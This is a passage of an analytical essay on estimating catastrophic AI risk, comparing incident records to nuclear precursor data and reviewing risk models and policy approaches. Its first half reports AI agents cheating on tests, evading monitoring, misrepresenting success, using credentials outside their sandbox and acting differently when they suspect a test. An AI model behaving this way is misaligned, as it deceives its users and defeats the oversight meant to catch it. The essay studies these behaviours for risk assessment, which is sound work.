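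Outsiders keep records too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases where agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines what coding agents did in real work sessions. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often different models cheat on the same tests. SecurityBrief New Zealand gives figures from a system OpenAI uses to monitor its own coding agents.

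| Record | Count or rate | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published cases, to mid-October | 19 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's security-test cases, July to September | 4 | Not comparable with ordinary use |
| METR's catalogue | 44 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's internal monitor, over five months | About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, none of the highest | Tens of millions of runs |
| Real coding sessions | About 2% for each of two severe behaviours | 8,600 sessions |
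| Gray Swan's tests | From 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Repeated runs of 25 scenarios |

The published cases don't come with a total number of runs, so readers can't tell how often such incidents occur. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand runs but reassuring in a hundred million. AI incidents also lack a unit as clearly defined as the reactor-year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on one dormant website, which could count as one incident or 17,000.

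Knowing the total number of runs doesn't settle how often AI agents misbehave either. OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert in at most about 1 run in 10,000, and many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the system. The study of real sessions found two behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success, each in about 1 session in 50, which is at least 200 times OpenAI's rate. The agents may have behaved differently, but the two projects also defined misbehaviour differently, used different detectors and covered different kinds of work, so neither rate can be taken as the rate for AI agents in general.

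### What goes unreported

The NRC's figures depend on a law that requires operators to report every failure of a safety function. An inspector works permanently at each plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". AI companies' disclosures of misbehaviour by their systems are largely voluntary. OpenAI acknowledged that it publicly disclosed the episode on the dormant website only after outsiders had published their findings. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This shows that 19 is a poor measure of how many outsiders were affected. It doesn't prove that the company held back dozens of cases, because one case can affect many organisations.

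A company that discloses more about its incidents can look worse than its rivals. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, but the difference may reflect little more than how much detail each company published. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Its own tests produced over 100 cheating solutions, and it chose the 18 it found most interesting, so the catalogue is a collection of notable cases rather than a representative sample.

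The count also depends on detection. In October, OpenAI added four cases that dated from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. The most recent months will therefore look safer than they were until investigators catch up. The company has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so the number of known cases could rise even if its agents behave better. Sattison similarly warns against reading overall trends into the NRC's nuclear precursor reports, because the agency repeatedly changed its criteria and models.

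### Models that suspect a test

Tests avoid some of these problems, because testers choose the number of runs and can examine them all. But a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

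A low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret under those conditions, because the same rate can occur whether or not suspicion affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 3 per cent of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, it would misbehave in 3 per cent of real tasks too. But if it misbehaved only when it suspected nothing, it did so in 75 per cent of those runs.

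Suspicion could also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's four cases, the developers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. A model may take risks it would otherwise avoid if its actions appear to have no real consequences. This doesn't explain every case, though. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports a replay of an incident from one of the institute's own tests, in which telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Test rates may therefore be higher or lower than the rates in real use, and nobody yet knows by how much.

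### A new model every few months

Reactors run for decades, so their operators can learn from a long record of similar machines. AI companies often replace a model before outsiders have finished studying it, and the next model may behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports how two Anthropic models behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment in which they were supposed to work. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent.

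Using the older model's rate to predict the newer model's would have given a figure about 13 times too high. That error overstated the risk, but a change in training could just as well raise the rate in a later model. The real fall may also be smaller than the measured one, because Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models.

Precursor estimates for reactors have changed this much too. The NRC's estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 cases of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of its estimate for the 1970s. Sattison credits more reliable systems and extra protection, although the absence of another accident like Three Mile Island in those two years must also have lowered the estimate. The difference is that the NRC could keep watching the improved plants. It found no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors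 over the decade to 2024, so the recent rate is a reasonable basis for predicting next year's.

Some tendencies carry over between AI models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models from every developer tested showed a tendency to cheat. The UK institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. It is safer to predict that the next model will sometimes cheat than to predict how often. AISI also warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, since a more capable model can do more harm each time it cheats. Risk could therefore rise even if models cheat less often.

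### What the records can calibrate

Despite these flaws, the records weaken the claim that forecasters of AI risk have nothing to learn from. A forecaster can predict how often the next version of a model will cheat on Gray Swan's scenarios, or how many serious cases OpenAI will report in a quarter, and find out within months whether the prediction was good, much sooner than with any forecast about 2100. The results would show who understands small failures, although skill at predicting those may not extend to catastrophes.

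Developers can also measure how well they detect misbehaviour. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is weaker evidence if there were few reports. With a hypothetical ten reports, a monitor that misses a quarter of cases would still have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging them all. Employees and monitors might also overlook the same well-hidden cases. Testers can get better evidence by planting known examples and counting how many the monitor flags.

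Response times are easier still to record. A company that took two months to discover a problem one year can check whether it takes two days the next. Unlike a model's cheating rate, these figures measure the safeguards themselves and may remain informative when the model changes, provided the new model isn't much better at avoiding detection.

### The step that nobody has measured

None of this shows how likely a small failure is to become a catastrophe. Suppose a developer had a complete record of its serious incidents, and there were 100 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 10 per cent. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance, it would be 1 in 100,000. The record would probably look the same in both cases for years. As with the inventions that humanity survived, a record without a catastrophe rules out only high probabilities. Even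 if each incident had a 3 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 100 did.

Reactor analysts use event trees to estimate how likely an incident was to become a major accident. The existing ways of grading AI incidents don't estimate this probability. METR scores how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide the fact. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, places several 2026 incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4. Such a grade can help people decide which incidents to investigate first, but it doesn't give the probability of reaching Level 4. The international scale for nuclear events has a similar limitation. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a near miss can score no higher than 3 out of 7, even if it had more than a one in ten chance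 of becoming a major accident.

People also disagree about which AI incidents are precursors. When an agent conceals a shortcut, someone who fears losing control of AI may see the first step towards disaster, while someone else may see an ordinary software fault that engineers will fix. Counting incidents more accurately won't settle this, because they disagree about what else would have to happen for such an incident to lead to disaster.

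Investigators could make incidents with today's AI more useful for risk assessment by recording what stopped each agent. After one serious incident in 2026, METR called for independent root cause investigations to establish, among other things, which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). With enough such reports, analysts could estimate how often the first few safeguards fail and whether they tend to fail together.

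The incidents would still provide no experience of the later safeguards. None of the 44 agents in METR's catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. METR judges that surviving a determined effort to shut an agent down would take abilities well beyond those it had observed. This is reassuring about the systems in the catalogue, but their incidents stayed small partly because the agents lacked the ability to go further. A more capable model could do the same things just as often and be much more likely to cause a catastrophe. AISI's own test in July gave a mild warning of how quickly severity can change. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated, even though its staff test such systems professionally.

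## How can risk be assessed when history gives no frequency?

Neither the inventions humanity has survived nor the AI incidents of 2026 show how often powerful AI would lead to catastrophe. Some analysts still estimate the probability by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and judging how likely each one is. Others doubt that everyone will ever accept one estimate, and look for policies that would work tolerably well whichever estimate is right. History can help with both approaches, mostly by providing evidence about particular steps or costs.

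### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used a chain of conditional probabilities for six things that would all have to happen by 2070. People would have to be able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the aims their developers intended ("aligned" systems) would have to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use would have to seek power in unintended ways, and gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. That outcome would have to amount to an existential catastrophe.

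Carlsmith gave each of the six steps a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, the result was roughly 5 per cent, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of the chain for the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. This version assumes AGI has been invented and adds a step to exclude cases in which somebody deliberately orders the harm. Fourteen respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert.

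| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
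| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |

A chain like this can show where people disagree. The fifth step concerns whether people could still contain a misbehaving system. Putting the experts' 75.9 per cent for that step into the other group's column raises that group's product from 18.7 to 24.9 per cent, which closes a little over half of the gap between the two groups. Bates attributes almost all of the gap to this step, which somewhat overstates its effect.

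History can inform some of these steps. Physicists built the atomic bomb despite their doubts, which is evidence about incentives, and past efforts to contain epidemics and computer worms are somewhat relevant to the fifth step. But no earlier technology had to be given the right aims, so forecasters have to judge the second step from experiments with AI.

The averages also don't show how much the respondents disagreed. To show this, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6 per cent, which Bates gives as the best estimate of the risk. Their ordinary mean was far higher, close to the 15 per cent that the essay contest's funder had given as its central estimate.

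Two steps are enough to show how the mean and the median differ. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, with both values equally likely. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and the averages multiply to 25 per cent. The product is 1 per cent in a quarter of cases, 9 per cent in half of them and 81 per cent in the remaining quarter. The median is therefore 9 per cent, although the mean is 25. One low factor keeps the product low because the other can't exceed 100 per cent.

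Bates concludes that people worried about AI systematically overestimate the risk. The simulations don't support this, because the mean is the right figure for anyone weighing expected losses. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute shows why, though they use it for another purpose. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and it missed in most of the cases consistent with the measurements. The median forecast would therefore have been a miss, but 2 per cent was still the right basis for deciding whether to prepare. Bates also concludes, more soundly, that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, research showing which it is would be very valuable.

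The random draws also treat the six answers as unrelated, so a simulated forecaster may combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment. Real forecasters tend to be more consistent. If the two probabilities in the two-step example were always both low or both high, their product would be either 1 or 81 per cent, and the mean would rise from 25 to 41 per cent.

### How the question is cut up

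Carlsmith acknowledged that the result may depend too much on the number of steps, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can't get an overall probability above 53 per cent with six steps, or above 28 per cent with twelve. He tried to correct for this with an appendix that uses fewer steps and states them in negative form.

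The path can reasonably be divided in more than one way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims but acknowledges that the two differ. For example, the review's list includes a separate claim that some AI systems will be aware of what they are and whether they are still in training.

Carlsmith's estimate is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5 per cent risk implies about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen.

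*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for catastrophe to occur, when one could equally ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice can change the estimate a great deal, even when the arithmetic is correct. With five conditions, each 80 per cent likely to be met, the estimated risk is 33 per cent if catastrophe requires all five, but 67 per cent if avoiding catastrophe requires all five.

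In his comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into parts can mislead, but replied that leaving it whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. That is a fair defence of splitting as a way to organise a disagreement, but an analyst who wants a usable number should build the chain in both directions and treat any large gap between the two answers as part of the uncertainty.

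### Bands in place of exact figures

Reactor engineers also multiply probabilities, but they can take many of them from records of component failures. No such records exist for neural networks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add that developers keep changing an AI system, and that it may fail in ways its designers never imagined. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

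Their version of probabilistic risk assessment starts with the AI system's features rather than a list of feared disasters. Assessors consider its capabilities, its subject knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each feature could cause harm through competence or incompetence. For example, a system might use its knowledge of chemistry to help a poisoner, or give a factory dangerous advice because it knows too little chemistry.

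Assessors then trace how each feature could lead to harm, and work backward from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They assign each path a band for likelihood, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

With so little data, giving a probability band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but bands widen quickly when assessors combine them. If a path has three steps, each with a probability of between 1 and 10 per cent, the whole path has a probability of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A regulator who would accept at most 1 in 100,000 couldn't tell from this assessment whether the system passes.

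History mainly helps assessors calibrate their estimates. Past disasters can show them what a given level of severity looks like, and tests or earlier use of similar AI systems can help them choose a likelihood band. Neither can show that they have found every path to harm, which was Weinberg's objection to the early reactor studies. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for risks nobody has thought of, but assessors can't determine its size from history, because past assessments of new technologies were off by factors ranging from two to more than a thousand.

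### Scenarios and networks

A workshop of 22 experts on AI, security and risk considered how to make such estimates more rigorous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* to compare two newer methods. They focus on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. Their group includes Wisakanto and developers of both methods, so the comparison is not independent.

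Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed the scenario-based method. They choose a few representative scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and means of attack. For each one they estimate the yearly damage without AI, using historical data where they can. Then they ask experts how much an AI system with given test scores would change each part of the estimate. For cyberattacks, the calculation is roughly

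yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of harm. The total damage is $20 million a year. If AI increased these figures to 60 groups, 6 attempts, 8 per cent and $2.5 million, the damage would be $72 million a year, 3.6 times as high, although no single factor had doubled. In practice the analysts use a spread of values for each factor, based on the experts' answers, and a computer draws from these spreads many times to produce a range of totals.

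Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it influences, together with tables that give the probability of each variable's values for every combination of influences. Its advantage is that evidence about one variable changes the estimates for others. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose half of all systems are strong and half are weak, and that strong ones succeed at each task 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 10 per cent. If a system succeeds at the first task, the chance that it is strong rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and its chance of succeeding at the second rises from 50 to 82 per cent. A model that treated the tasks as unrelated would leave the chance of success at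 the second task at 50 per cent.

| | Scenario-based estimates | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage would this kind of attack do, and which step limits it? | Has the risk crossed a threshold that should trigger action? |
| Use of history | Damage before AI, and a check on predictions of past years | Starting probabilities, which new incidents then revise |
| Main weakness | A few scenarios may cover only a small part of the risk | The tables need far more probabilities than anyone has data for |

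The tables in a network can grow fast. A variable with three yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. Most scenario models avoid this problem by assuming that their factors are independent, even though ten factors form 45 pairs that might be related. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders constantly responding to each other.

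History is a less reliable input to either method than it sounds. Incident reports often omit which tools the attackers used, and estimates of the same damage vary widely between sources. The common databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to measure what attacks looked like without it.

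### Checking a model before the disaster

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past events the way insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. The model is also meant to help people avoid the very events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues found partial checks but no solution to this problem.

The most promising method is to test one step of a risk model at a time. Researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare the difference in their results with what the risk model assumed. Analysts can also vary an uncertain input. If the risk estimate hardly changes, a mistake in that input matters little. But the estimate can still be wrong, for example if the analysts have left out an important scenario.

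Experts estimate most of the missing numbers, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Some researchers therefore ask language models to act as experts. This is inexpensive, and early results correlate well with human estimates. But the method is circular, because the models estimating the danger are the same kind of system as those being assessed. The human estimates used for comparison are also uncertain.

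The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Climate scientists already combine models. Two models' estimates of the total damage might differ by a factor of ten while both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, which is often what a government most needs to know. This agreement is reassuring only if the models are different enough, because models that rely on the same experts and test scores can share the same errors.

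The participants also thought that many current methods give only lower bounds on risk, because they add up just the scenarios someone chose to study. A lower bound can justify a precaution, but it can't justify calling a system safe.

### Choosing without a probability

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, can be used without an agreed estimate. Analysts start with several candidate policies, work out how each would do in a large number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the policies to cope with those conditions and test them again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. The usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best policy for it.

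One way to compare policies without probabilities is by regret, the difference between a policy's cost in a given future and the cost of the best policy for that future. The table below gives invented costs for three policies in three futures, with the regret in brackets. Under light rules, governments hardly restrict AI. Under triggered rules, they tighten restrictions when some measurement reaches a set level. Under strict limits, they restrict it from the start.

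| Policy | Slow and benign | Fast and benign | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Triggered rules | 5 (5) | 10 (10) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Strict limits | 20 (20) | 40 (40) | 10 (0) | 40 |

In the fast and dangerous future, strict limits have the lowest loss, 10, and light rules have a loss of 100, so the regret for light rules is 90. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will choose triggered rules, even though in each of the three futures some other policy has a lower loss.

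The result depends on the trigger working in time. If it comes too late, triggered rules might cost 90 in the dangerous future instead of 30. Their largest regret would then be 80, and strict limits would be the better choice. The two policies tie when triggered rules cost 50 in that future, so the government only needs to judge whether their cost is likely to be above or below 50.

One objection to the regret rule is that it gives the dangerous future the same weight whether its probability is 50 per cent or one in a million. If the two benign futures are equally likely, light rules have the lowest expected loss when the chance of the dangerous future is below about 10 per cent, triggered rules when it is between about 10 and 53 per cent, and strict limits when it is higher. With the late trigger, triggered rules never have the lowest expected loss. Someone confident that the chance of the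 dangerous future is below 1 per cent therefore has good reason to reject the regret rule, but the case for using it is much stronger for someone who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

The result also depends on which futures the table includes. Without the dangerous one, light rules would have ranked first, with no regret. The table also leaves out a slow and dangerous future, in which a trigger would have more time to work. Analysts can use history to find futures they might otherwise overlook and to get some idea of the losses. For example, the long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines is a reminder that strict limits can lead to deaths.

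### Setting the trigger

Several AI companies have promised in their safety frameworks to pause a release or tighten security if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Jackson and colleagues find that most of these thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. A common one is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", or real help, to somebody making a biological weapon, but the companies rarely say how much help is meaningful. California's law on frontier AI defines the harm it concerns more specifically, as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A regulator would still have to judge beforehand whether a given model could contribute to such an event.

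Test scores show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Once leading models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Governments could instead act when an incident occurs. An attack is harder to dispute than a test score, but by then somebody has already been harmed, and the next attack could be far worse.

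The rules could also come too late. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. A government that needs a year to write and enforce a rule after the trigger is reached would then be regulating systems that can complete tasks about ten times as long as systems could when it was reached. A lower trigger would give the government more time, but a very sensitive one would often tighten the rules unnecessarily. In the fast and benign future, the policy could be nearly as burdensome as strict limits.

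A better remedy is to shorten the delay by writing the rules, hiring the staff and agreeing on who takes the measurements before the trigger is reached. *Radical Optionality* argues for this kind of preparation on the grounds that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. The IAEA was founded eleven years after the Baruch Plan, which is a reason to start early, because a trigger is little use if the body that should respond doesn't exist yet.

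### Working back from a good future

Someone has to think of the futures and policies before anyone can compare them. In June 2024 RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, held a one-day workshop in Washington to test a way of using history to come up with them. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, whose 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress.

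The organisers used backcasting, in which people imagine that they already live in a desirable future and work out how society got there. This avoids following every possible path forward from the present, and it focuses on what people want rather than what is most likely. Participants split into two groups, each describing a different flourishing world in 2045. In one, each person had two household robots, and a tool let billions of people vote on decisions directly. In the other, people with AI implants lived in harmony with people without them. Each group imagined it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how its world came about, and a journalist interviewed the group in that role.

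Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and stock market bubbles, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The groups then reworked their accounts. They had mostly criticised the scenarios in the morning, but in the afternoon they discussed larger changes, including whether institutions built for the twentieth century would still work. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift.

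The history may have broadened participants' thinking, but the workshop can't show that it did. Both groups heard the same history at the same time, so there was no comparison group. People often think more broadly in a second session anyway, once they have raised their first objections. The organisers had also sent everyone 30 pages on the historical cases beforehand, so the history could have influenced the morning session too. Most participants already had some connection with one of the two organisations. By the end, many of them expected AI to concentrate economic power and create monopolies, but that may be because they had just heard about monopolies over lunch.

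Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they made no formal evaluation, and suggest giving the case studies to some future workshops and not to others, with surveys before and after. That would be a good test of whether history widens people's thinking, but not of whether it makes their thinking more accurate. Their workshop also deliberately left out doomsday scenarios, so it has no bearing on the probability of catastrophe.

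History can help people question a scenario's assumptions. The robot world scenario required the global economy to grow twentyfold by 2045, and the participants doubted this because new technologies have not always raised productivity. Their doubt was reasonable, because the economy would have to grow by about 15 per cent a year for 21 years, roughly three times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era.

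### Preparing to recover

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They judge a policy by whether it would still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions were wrong. This test resembles Lempert's idea of robustness, but they apply it by argument rather than calculation.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts resilience measures into four groups and calls three of them "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more open. The third provides direct defences, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. There would be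 some regret, since an early warning system costs money even if there is never anything to warn about, but the amounts are small compared with the possible losses.

The remaining group, which includes releasing models openly, promoting competition and dividing authority among several regulators, is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would prevent a dangerous concentration of power and avoid dependence on any single safeguard. Although they concede that the measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, they recommend them for now, provided governments are ready to change course. But an openly released model can't be recalled, so open release fails their own test if AI is not a normal technology.

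The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) takes its historical evidence mainly from computer security. It notes that internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best.

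This is good evidence about harms that people can survive and learn from. The early worms did a lot of damage, but victims could restore their computers and fix the flaw. The same approach is less promising for a pandemic, because no remedy can reach billions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attack requires many steps beyond obtaining information, and that governments can obstruct those steps now by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Resilience could help against an AI takeover only in its early stages, while people could still respond.

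Adaptation may also be too slow. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes it as a cycle that society has to keep repeating. If each cycle takes years and AI changes every few months, adaptation will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems can give defenders some time, but they think it would be a few months at most.

They also acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies and companies to cooperate, and that American governments have so far done little of what they recommend. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected defence. Private money may be starting to change this. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky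 (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming part of America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. A government that plans to rely on recovery would first have to reverse that trend. Until it does, it has more reason to keep a trigger for stricter rules.
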